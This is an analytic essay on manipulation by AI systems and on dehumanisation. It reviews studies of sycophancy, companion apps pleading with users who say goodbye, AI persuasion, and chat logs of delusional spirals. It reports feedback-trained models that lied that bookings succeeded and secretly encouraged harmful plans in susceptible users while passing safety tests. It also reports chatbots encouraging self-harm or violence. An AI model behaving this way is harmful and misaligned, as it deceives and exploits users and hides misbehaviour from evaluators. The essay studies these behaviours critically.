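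Carroll and colleagues describe several ways to make this definition precise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say, roughly, that a system intends an action if it takes that action when it has alternatives, and expects no better result from any of them, given its own model of the world and goals. Ashton requires that the system foresee the result, be able to observe whether it happens, and benefit from it. Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A developer could apply this last definition by retraining the companion app with simulated users who leave as soon as it begs. If the app stops begging, it probably begged because that kept people talking.

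But that experiment mostly shows what the training process rewards, and a simple ranking formula could pass it without planning anything. The other definitions require knowledge of a system's goals and its model of the world, which are often impossible to determine from its internal settings. Carroll and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it makes an influence manipulative.

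Another reply is that the intention can be the designers'. If a company builds an app to keep lonely people talking for longer, the app is its instrument, just as a forged letter is a swindler's. This doesn't cover influences that the designers never foresaw, but the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even between humans, manipulation requires only that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about the means. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem manipulative and make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. By Baron's standard, a company that tells a system to increase engagement and never checks how it does so could be manipulating its users. This standard is sensible for assigning blame, but it makes the same pleading message manipulative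 or innocent depending on how careful the engineers were.

The remaining option is to drop intent from the definition. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define an output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do; works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and is likely to degrade the user's decision-making. They quote Susser and colleagues' definition, which contains the word "intentionally", but leave the word out of their own. A cautious variant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sven Nyholm, calls such influences "manipulation-like". Klenk's blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on whether an influence is accidental. The influence of recommender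 systems and generative AI can be non-accidental even if the systems have no intentions.

Klenk's 2021 paper also raises the possibility that machines can *only* manipulate. If a machine can't understand what a reason is, it can't aim to reveal one. On this view, a navigation app would be manipulative when it shows a driver a traffic jam. It seems better to ask why the designers chose to show the jam. Presumably they did so because drivers have good reason to avoid it.

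A definition of manipulation that does not require intent is the most useful for finding and preventing it, because an investigator can apply it to what a system does. The working definition used here, influence that bypasses or misuses a person's capacity to decide for reasons, does not require intent. One drawback, which Carroll and colleagues point out, is that a system that produced a manipulative message once, by chance, would count as having manipulated someone. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and whether the behaviour is likely to recur.

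### Incentives, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on one definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. To find such incentives, researchers draw a diagram of what affects what. In a recommender's diagram, for example, the system observes the user's state, chooses a post and receives a reward at each step. If a path leads from the choice, through the user's future state, to later rewards, the system has an incentive to change the user.

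A hypothetical case shows why the time span matters. A documentary keeps a viewer watching for 10 minutes a day and leaves her tastes unchanged. A series full of cliffhangers holds her for only 8 minutes on the first day, but it gets her hooked, and she watches for 15 minutes on each later day. A system that maximises viewing over one day picks the documentary, but one that maximises it over three days picks the series, because the change in her raises her total viewing to 38 minutes, compared with 30 for the documentary.

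A system with an incentive to manipulate may not act on it, since it may have too little data or training to discover the strategy. A system can also manipulate without an incentive, as when a language model picks up manipulative phrases by imitating the people who wrote its training text. Shortening the time span a system optimises over may not remove the pressure to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues note that a company that keeps retraining and adjusting such a system to raise profits may still select for long-term manipulation.

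Covertness is hard to measure. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed an influence, but users may be wrong about how the system works, or may say yes because the question suggests it. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, since people who are aware of an influence and don't agree to it are being coerced. Janice is a counterexample, because she is aware of her father's pressure and hasn't agreed to it, but is still free to go to New York. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* more plausibly treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

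To apply the comparative test of harm to a recommender, researchers can try to estimate how users' preferences would have shifted without it. They have to decide whether the alternative is random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. They also have to decide which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid that second decision by classing *all* intentional influence on users as manipulation, but this would include a program that chooses maths exercises to teach pupils.

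### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harms from process harms, which makes some of these judgements easier. An outcome harm comes from what people do or believe after being persuaded. Even rational persuasion can cause one. For example, a chatbot might give a user sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the user might then develop an eating disorder. A process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. On this view, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but manipulation always does, even if the outcome is good.

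So people can suffer a process harm while acquiring a true belief. In a hypothetical case, a father is unsure whether the measles vaccine is safe. A chatbot has learned that he dreads looking like a bad parent, so it repeatedly tells him that other families will despise him, and it never mentions the evidence. He comes to believe, correctly, that the vaccine is safe, and his daughter gets vaccinated. But the same method could have convinced him that the vaccine was dangerous. He can't answer a friend's doubts, and he doesn't know what sort of evidence should change his mind. If the chatbot had shown him the results of safety studies, he would have reached the same belief, and he would have been able to answer his friend and known what evidence should change his mind.

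Whether he was *harmed* is less clear. Like the man with the blood-pressure app, he is better off on balance, so the answer depends on whether deciding for his own reasons is one of his interests. Susser and colleagues think it is, and argue that even a well-meaning manipulator harms people by making them "opaque" to themselves, though the benefits may occasionally justify the manipulation.

Others doubt that manipulation always damages autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that victims of manipulation still make their own choices, and that autonomous people wouldn't want to eliminate manipulation altogether, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so experiments are needed to determine whether a technology reduces autonomy. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore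 overstate their case when they cite a "widespread consensus" against process harms.

They have a better, practical argument for studying the process. Outcomes depend heavily on the person, since advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. But a reviewer can look for false urgency, threats or induced guilt in a conversation without knowing what happened to the user later. Real conversations often mix good arguments with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites medical evidence and also shames a client about his body, so the reviewer has to judge individual messages as well as the whole conversation. This check would still pass sound dietary advice that led to an eating disorder, so developers also need to find out what happens to users afterwards.

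## How trained systems come to manipulate, and how strong the effects are

A chatbot may send messages that create false urgency or induce guilt even if nobody at the company wrote or asked for them. Training can produce such messages if they increase whatever outcome the company rewards.

Discussions of how much these messages affect people often conflate three claims: that AI systems change what people think or do, that they use manipulative tactics, and that their users end up worse off. None of these implies the others. A chatbot can change someone's mind with good evidence, beg a user to stay and have no effect, or seriously harm someone by making a factual mistake.

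### How approval comes to reward manipulation

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up clicks. The training runs in a loop:

1. The model writes replies that vary a little by chance, and some of them flatter the user more than others.
2. Users click thumbs-up more often on some kinds of reply, including flattering ones.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely.
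4. The company releases the updated model and collects new clicks. Since the typical reply is now more flattering, chance variation produces some replies that flatter more than any the old model wrote.

A system can learn to flatter users even if nobody wants it to. The company can tell from a click that a user liked a reply, but not why, so it rewards welcome falsehoods as well as good advice.

Even a small difference in approval can have a large effect over many rounds of training. In a simplified, hypothetical example, users approve of 60% of a chatbot's honest replies and 70% of its flattering ones. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The ratio of flattering to honest replies therefore grows by a factor of 70/60, or about 1.17, per round. If flattering replies start at 10%, they reach 34% after ten rounds,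 71% after twenty and 92% after thirty. Real training is more complicated, and companies add other signals to limit flattery, but the difference in approval still favours flattering replies.

The loop works the same way if the company rewards time spent or messages sent instead of clicks. If users of a companion app stay slightly longer when it sounds hurt, training will make it sound hurt more often.

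### An early demonstration with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this loop experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model whose answers were almost all unproblematic. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The training method needed only a good or bad label for each conversation, which is roughly what a company gets from thumbs-up buttons.

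The simulated users gave misleading feedback for reasons that also apply to people. Some liked to hear their own views confirmed. Others judged a reply before its consequences appeared, or couldn't see what the chatbot had done. In one setting, a tool for booking travel failed and users reacted badly when told, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or act violently. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

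At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixture of users. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

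Training on user approval would favour a chatbot that learns to tell which users want encouragement. Suppose that, of 100 users, 2 approve only of encouragement and 98 approve only of caution. A chatbot that cautions everyone earns 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone earns 2. A chatbot that encourages only the 2 who want it and cautions the rest earns all 100.

Such behaviour is hard to catch with standard tests. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they matched those of the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful replies but improved the test scores. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot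 stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Noggle's account of manipulation holds that a sincere influencer is not a manipulator, but these justifications may not show that the model was sincere, because the reasoning a model writes down may not determine its answer. The training had rewarded the advice, and the justification seems to have been a side effect.

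Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. This went against the prediction that systems optimising over longer periods should have more to gain from changing people, as in the earlier case of the viewer who gets hooked on cliffhangers. The researchers attribute the result to their training method, which became unstable over longer conversations.

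The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harm, so it shows what a model can learn from such feedback but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from real people taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update later provided a rough commercial parallel. Neither case shows a commercial model singling out susceptible users.

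### What real users reward

Later work has tested the simulation's assumption that people reward replies that may be bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

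Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half the chatbots took the participant's side and half disapproved. Participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two experiments with imagined conflicts, willingness fell by 28% and 21%. These judgements did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

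Despite this, participants in the live chat rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot with similar questions. A company that trained its chatbot to optimise either measure would make it more sycophantic without intending to, and users would have little reason to complain. Some participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they don't seem to have noticed that it was taking their side.

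The evidence that this harms anyone is weaker. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The comparative test of harm requires knowing how participants would have felt without consulting a chatbot. The experiments also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone later made up with a friend. Some participants in the live chat may have had nothing to apologise for.

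If the effect lasts, it also harms people who never used the chatbot, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology. A company that surveys only its users would miss this harm.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

When a companion app pleads with a user to stay, it goes against what the user has just said they want, whereas sycophancy often gives users something they like. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps react when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

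Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) contained at least one manipulative tactic. The share was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

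This is good evidence that the apps use such tactics, but we can learn little from it about why they do. The companies may have instructed the models to plead, or the models may have learned to do so from training on engagement. On some of the apps, users create the characters, so a reply may also be possessive because someone wrote the character that way. Flourish showed none of these tactics, so a companion doesn't have to behave this way.

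To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative reply based on the audit. In a separate experiment, which used a slightly different neutral farewell, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages.

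| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Language of physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

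Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, though the largest increase in time was 82 seconds. Curiosity explained the effect of hinting at something participants would miss, while anger led people to write more messages in response to the other tactics. Participants didn't stay out of enjoyment, and guilt explained none of the effects, even when the companion claimed to exist only for the user. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where participants wrote back, they said again that they wanted to leave, and many of the replies were simply polite.

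However, the researchers told participants to send a goodbye after a fixed time, so some may have had no strong wish to go. The effect could be smaller for someone who needs to sleep, or larger for someone who has grown attached to a companion over months. A second experiment found no difference between people who had chatted for 5 minutes and those who had chatted for 15, but neither is long enough to form much of an attachment. An app can also use the tactic only when a user says goodbye. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye, though users said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

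The last column of the table matters for training because a company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would tend to drop the crude tactics and keep the most effective one. Readers disliked being grabbed by the arm or told that the companion needed them. Hinting at something they would miss held people longest, and it made them no more likely to want to quit than the neutral farewell did. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the research, adds that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. This suggests that recognising a tactic offers some protection, as Susser and colleagues would expect.

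None of this establishes that the apps harm their users. Eighty seconds is a trivial loss for most people, and De Freitas's earlier research found that companions can relieve loneliness. The stronger complaint is that the tactics kept people in a conversation without making it more enjoyable, often after they had said twice that they wanted to leave.

### How far AI can change opinions

The evidence that AI systems persuade people is much stronger than the evidence that they harm people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

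The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Ordinary people moved it by 5 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, professional canvassers moved opinion by 7 points. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) similarly found, in experiments with 19,145 participants, that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

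AI systems can also persuade people to give money. In the final experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

The systems seem to be more persuasive largely because they supply more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters the researchers had coached. Across the groups of people and AI systems in the first two experiments, the number of claims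 accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness.

Participants were largely unable to tell which of the systems' claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This makes the persuasion less clearly rational, even though the systems gave people claims they could try to assess. A system that makes claims because they persuade, whether or not they are true, meets Klenk's test of indifference to reasons. It may also meet the definition proposed by El-Sayed and colleagues, which includes misrepresenting information. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate, so the size of the change in opinion doesn't show whether people were persuaded by mostly accurate information or by many false claims.

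Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later (median ten). Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

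The experiments also gave the persuaders unusually good conditions, since participants spent a whole conversation on one proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such long, focused conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid study, and that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. People's existing attitudes and limited attention have long made it hard to produce lasting changes of opinion on a large scale, and AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

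### Whether personal tailoring helps

The evidence so far gives only limited support to the idea that tailored arguments work better. In political persuasion experiments, a message customised to its reader can have little more effect than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In most conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those led by information. Many worries about manipulation nevertheless assume that a system becomes more powerful when it knows its target, as with Susser and colleagues' imagined psychiatrist, whose advertisements reach people when they feel worst.

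AI's advantage over human persuaders was also statistically significant in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. A system doesn't need a detailed profile of someone if the same stream of claims works on almost everyone. The advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7 points compared with 5.4, so targeting them might make persuasion slightly more effective.

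A sycophantic chatbot also tailors its answers, by agreeing with what the user already thinks, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that such agreement makes people more certain. The chatbot needs no profile of the user, because users describe their side of a quarrel when they ask for advice. The evidence that a chatbot can entrench a user's view by adapting to it is therefore stronger than the evidence that tailored arguments change views better than generic ones.

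Tailoring can also mean choosing *whom* to manipulate, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do. A study of average effects could easily miss this. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users by 50 points and everyone else by nothing, the average effect would be 1 point. To detect this, researchers would have to look at the distribution of effects or identify the susceptible users in advance.

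### Chat logs and clinical reports of delusion

The experiments described so far have comparison groups but measure fairly mild outcomes, such as a changed opinion or an extra minute in an app. Evidence about severe harm comes mostly from people who have already suffered it. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which users showed signs of delusional thinking. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. Many of the users came from a support group for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, some had appeared in news stories, and one died by suicide. Relatives supplied some of the logs.

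The collection contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. Ifländer and colleagues mistakenly describe it as more than 391,000 *conversations*. There were too many messages to read closely, so Moore and colleagues had a language model label them with 28 codes, such as whether a chatbot claimed to be sentient. The model's labels matched the researchers' majority judgement 78% of the time on a sample of 560 messages.

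The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. Moore and colleagues give two figures for the share of chatbot messages that showed signs of sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80%. All of the users had come to treat the chatbot as sentient in some way, and around half had developed pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as travelling faster than light.

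Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages and violent thoughts towards others in 82, and the researchers checked all of these messages by hand. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. After violent messages, it encouraged violence in a third of cases. Moore and colleagues also give the last figure as 17%, probably by mistake, since the chatbot *discouraged* violence in 16.7% of cases.

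These replies are dangerous whatever caused the user's delusions. But the percentages describe a small number of messages from very few people, and the same user may have written many of them. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how chatbots usually respond in a crisis.

The causes of the delusions are much harder to establish, partly because of how the cases were selected. The researchers looked for people who reported harm and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The collection can show what happens in conversations that go wrong, but not how often they do. It also has no comparison group. Cheng and colleagues found plenty of sycophancy in ordinary advice, so finding it in these logs doesn't distinguish them from the conversations of people who remained well.

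Cases like these would occur even if chatbots caused no delusions. If 1,000 people in a country developed delusions each year regardless of the technology they used, and half of them talked to a chatbot every day, 500 of them would have long records of delusional conversations. The content of a delusion also can't establish whether a chatbot caused it. Moore and colleagues note that a 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

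Clinical reports have the same difficulty. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatric case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and Pierre and colleagues' report on a single case. Such records can be more reliable than a user's own account of being ill. But a person who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and look for someone who will discuss their ideas, and so use a chatbot more. Heavy use would then come before the diagnosis without having caused the illness.

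The length of the conversations is ambiguous for similar reasons. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. These messages may have kept users talking, an effect that a system trained on engagement might learn to exploit. But users already absorbed in the relationship would be more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep writing. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was over seven times more likely than usual to do the same.

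There are still good reasons to suspect that chatbots make some delusions worse. Friends and doctors usually question a strange belief, and cognitive models of psychosis suggest that uncritical agreement can help turn an overvalued idea into a delusion. Cheng and colleagues showed experimentally that agreement from a chatbot increases ordinary people's confidence that they are right. One user in the logs began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. It is much less certain that chatbots also start delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

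To find out, researchers would need to follow similar people with different patterns of chatbot use, and record their mental health before heavy use began. They could also test whether a less sycophantic model leads to fewer problems, as long as they protected at-risk participants. A result for one kind of chatbot might not apply to another. Moore and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list.

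Critics also risk counting too much as delusion. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) accept that chatbots have caused serious harm, but object to treating everyone who has a close relationship with one as confused. Many such users, including neurodivergent people, know that they are talking to a machine. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, users protested that they were losing something that mattered to them, and critics took the protests as further evidence of unhealthy dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that this leaves users with no way to defend themselves, since critics treat anything they say in favour of the relationship as a symptom.

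This objection applies to some of the labels in the chat-log study, which counts treating a chatbot as a person as delusional content. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can also fit conversations without delusions. The objection applies less to the worst cases in the logs, such as the user who came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient machines and that its employees had to die. Researchers can distinguish such cases from attachment by asking whether users can still consider that they might be wrong, and whether they can still work, sleep and maintain relationships with other people.

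## Dehumanisation: what it is and how machine learning may cause it

Dehumanisation means depicting, treating or perceiving people as less than fully human. A language model can produce text that likens immigrants to vermin. An employer can let a score determine who keeps a job, without hearing from the people scored. And people who deal with warm, talkative machines may come to think less of human beings. These are separate complaints, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

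### Animals and machines

Defining dehumanisation requires a definition of "human". In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam argues that people use the word in two senses. Some characteristics seem to set humans apart from other animals, such as refinement, self-control, moral sense and complex thought. Others seem central to human nature whether or not animals share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own. When Haslam's team asked people to rate how human personality traits were in each sense, the two sets of ratings were unrelated or negatively related.

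Animalistic dehumanisation denies people the characteristics that seem uniquely human, so they appear coarse, childish or driven by appetite. It tends to come with disgust or contempt. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies them human nature, so they appear cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable. This form tends to come with indifference and can occur without a despised minority. In one early experiment, participants associated businesspeople with automata and artists with animals.

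Objectification overlaps with the mechanistic form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* defines it roughly as seeing or treating a person, usually a woman, as an object. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, identified seven features of such treatment, which Papadaki (2012), in *Understanding Objectification*, lists in full:

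- instrumentality: using the person as a tool
- denial of autonomy: acting as if the person could not make their own decisions
- inertness: acting as if the person could not do anything
- fungibility: swapping the person for others, or for things, as if they were all the same
- violability: acting as if it were permissible to break into or damage the person
- ownership: acting as if someone could buy or sell the person
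- denial of subjectivity: ignoring the person's experiences and feelings

Objectification and dehumanisation can occur separately. A propagandist who calls a group rats dehumanises them without likening them to objects, because people don't think of objects as alive and dangerous. Objectification can also be harmless, as in Nussbaum's example of resting your head on your lover's stomach as if it were a pillow, provided your lover agrees and you treat them as more than a pillow the rest of the time.

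Dehumanisation also differs from discrimination and from plain impersonality. Suppose a warehouse makes its staff wear wristbands that time every movement, and software docks their pay for each pause. If the software docked only women's pay, the company would be discriminating. If it docks everyone's pay alike, even when someone stops because she feels faint, the company isn't discriminating, but it is treating its staff as parts of a machine. The vending machine in the canteen is merely impersonal, because a worker's feelings or reasons ought not to change the price of a sandwich. A reasonable test is whether the treatment ignores something about a person's feelings, reasons or individuality that ought to count. The test is only as clear as our views about what ought to count, and people disagree about that.

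### Cruelty towards people seen as fully human

Much of the interest in dehumanisation comes from the idea that people care about other humans, and so find it easier to hurt those they regard as less than human. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), the psychologist Harriet Over argues that this idea explains much less than it seems to.

Nazi propaganda called Jews parasites, but often in the same text it also called them swindlers, traitors and enemies, and only a human can be a traitor. Killers have also humiliated their victims and made them watch others die, which makes sense only if the killers knew that their victims could feel shame and grief. Over concludes that groups may suffer *because* others credit them with human qualities such as spite and cunning. People also think of babies and pets as lacking many human qualities, yet look after them devotedly.

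Over also questions how psychologists measure humanness. Haslam's team asked what distinguishes humans from other species, and got answers such as civility and rationality. If they had asked what distinguishes humans from angels, she suggests, people might have named greed, jealousy and laziness. By that measure, a group seen as greedy and jealous would count as especially human.

In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) reply that Over attacks a straw man and ignores much of the evidence. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) agree that she attacks an exaggerated version of the theory, but think her suggestions raise questions the field needs to answer.

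The best historical evidence partly supports both sides. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) analysed the words for mental states in Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. Before the Holocaust, the propaganda increasingly denied that Jews had basic human experiences, as the theory predicts. After the killing began, it credited them with more capacity to plan and act on purpose, which is closer to Over's picture of a cunning enemy. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists had moved from dehumanising Jews to demonising them.

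Over's objection is strongest against the causal claim that seeing people as less than human leads to harming them. It is weaker against complaints about how people are treated, since the warehouse can wrong its workers even if every manager there would agree that they are fully human. The objection also applies better to hatred than to indifference, which is the more likely failing of a company that manages people through software.

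### Output that depicts groups as less than human

Machine-learning systems can dehumanise people most directly by producing words or images that do so. Some older image-tagging systems, for example, confused people with animals. Language models can also produce dehumanising text. *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate-speech detectors, includes text about many social groups from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. Of its 239 samples about immigrants, 52% were labelled hateful. The samples were collected to test detectors, so this percentage doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see such text. The models are also several generations old.

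Two of the samples show why "hateful" and "dehumanising" are different labels. In one, GPT-3.5 describes Native Americans as dirty, uncivilised and primitive, and says they deserve eradication. This almost exactly matches Haslam's definition of animalistic dehumanisation. In the other, GPT-4 describes undocumented people as a nuisance who sneak around and break the law. This is also hateful, but it accuses them of human wrongdoing. Testing only for hate would group the two samples together, while testing only for comparisons with animals would miss the second.

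Automatic detection of dehumanising language has been poor. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024) compared two methods of finding it in film subtitles and web pages. The first, which used keywords and a score for negative wording, found about 75% of the dehumanising passages, but roughly three in four of the passages it flagged were false alarms. The second, a language model trained on hate speech and then on labelled examples of dehumanisation, had a false alarm rate of about 35% among the passages it flagged, but found only 55% of the dehumanising ones. A company that relied on either method to screen a chatbot's replies would annoy many users by blocking harmless replies or let many dehumanising ones through. Larger recent models may well do better.

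No published test seems to measure how often the leading models of 2026 depict groups as less than human, separately from hate or toxicity in general. Developers have worked on hate speech for years, so blatant cases are probably rare unless a user tries to elicit them. Subtler cases are harder to rule out. A model's stories might describe the thoughts and feelings of characters of one nationality, but only the appearance and actions of characters of another. Researchers could test for this by asking for thousands of stories that differ only in the characters' nationality and counting the words for mental states, much as Landry and colleagues did with propaganda.

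Designers can also build a narrow idea of humanness into a product. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reports interviews with people who create humanlike AI. The interviewees complained that users found their bots "childlike" or not eloquent enough, and they often associated robots with behaviour that many autistic people prefer, such as communicating by text. The study calls this an explicit dehumanisation of neurodivergence, which goes too far. As Over points out, associating two things doesn't mean thinking they are alike, and a designer who associates texting with robots may never have thought about autistic people at all. But the practical worry is sound. If "humanlike" comes to mean fluent, warm and quick with small talk, people who are none of these things will fall short of a standard that a machine meets.

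### Decisions that treat a person as a data profile

A second kind of complaint is about systems that make decisions about people without depicting them. Suppose a 24-year-old woman applies for a loan. A model finds that 30 out of 100 past applicants with similar records failed to repay, so the lender turns her down. She has just accepted a permanent job, but the form had no question about that.

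The argument from dignity goes like this:

1. People have their own reasons and circumstances, and those who make important decisions about them owe them some attention to these.
2. A model sees only the recorded features that a person shares with others.
3. A lender that relies on the model alone therefore treats her as interchangeable with those 100 past applicants, and nothing she could say would make a difference.
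4. So the lender wrongs her, even if the 30% estimate is accurate and even if she would in fact have failed to repay.

German constitutional law contains a well-known version of this idea. Article 1 of the Basic Law makes human dignity inviolable, and in the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig proposed that the state violates dignity by reducing a person to a mere object. The Federal Constitutional Court applied this to data in 1969. It held that the state may not forcibly register and catalogue a person's whole personality, even for anonymous statistics, because that would treat the person as a thing. But the court allowed the survey in question, including its questions about holidays. A year later, in a wiretapping case, it conceded that the formula gives only a general direction, because people must often submit to the law regardless of their interests. The rule therefore doesn't forbid every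 decision based on a file. It also primarily binds the state, whereas most scoring systems belong to companies.

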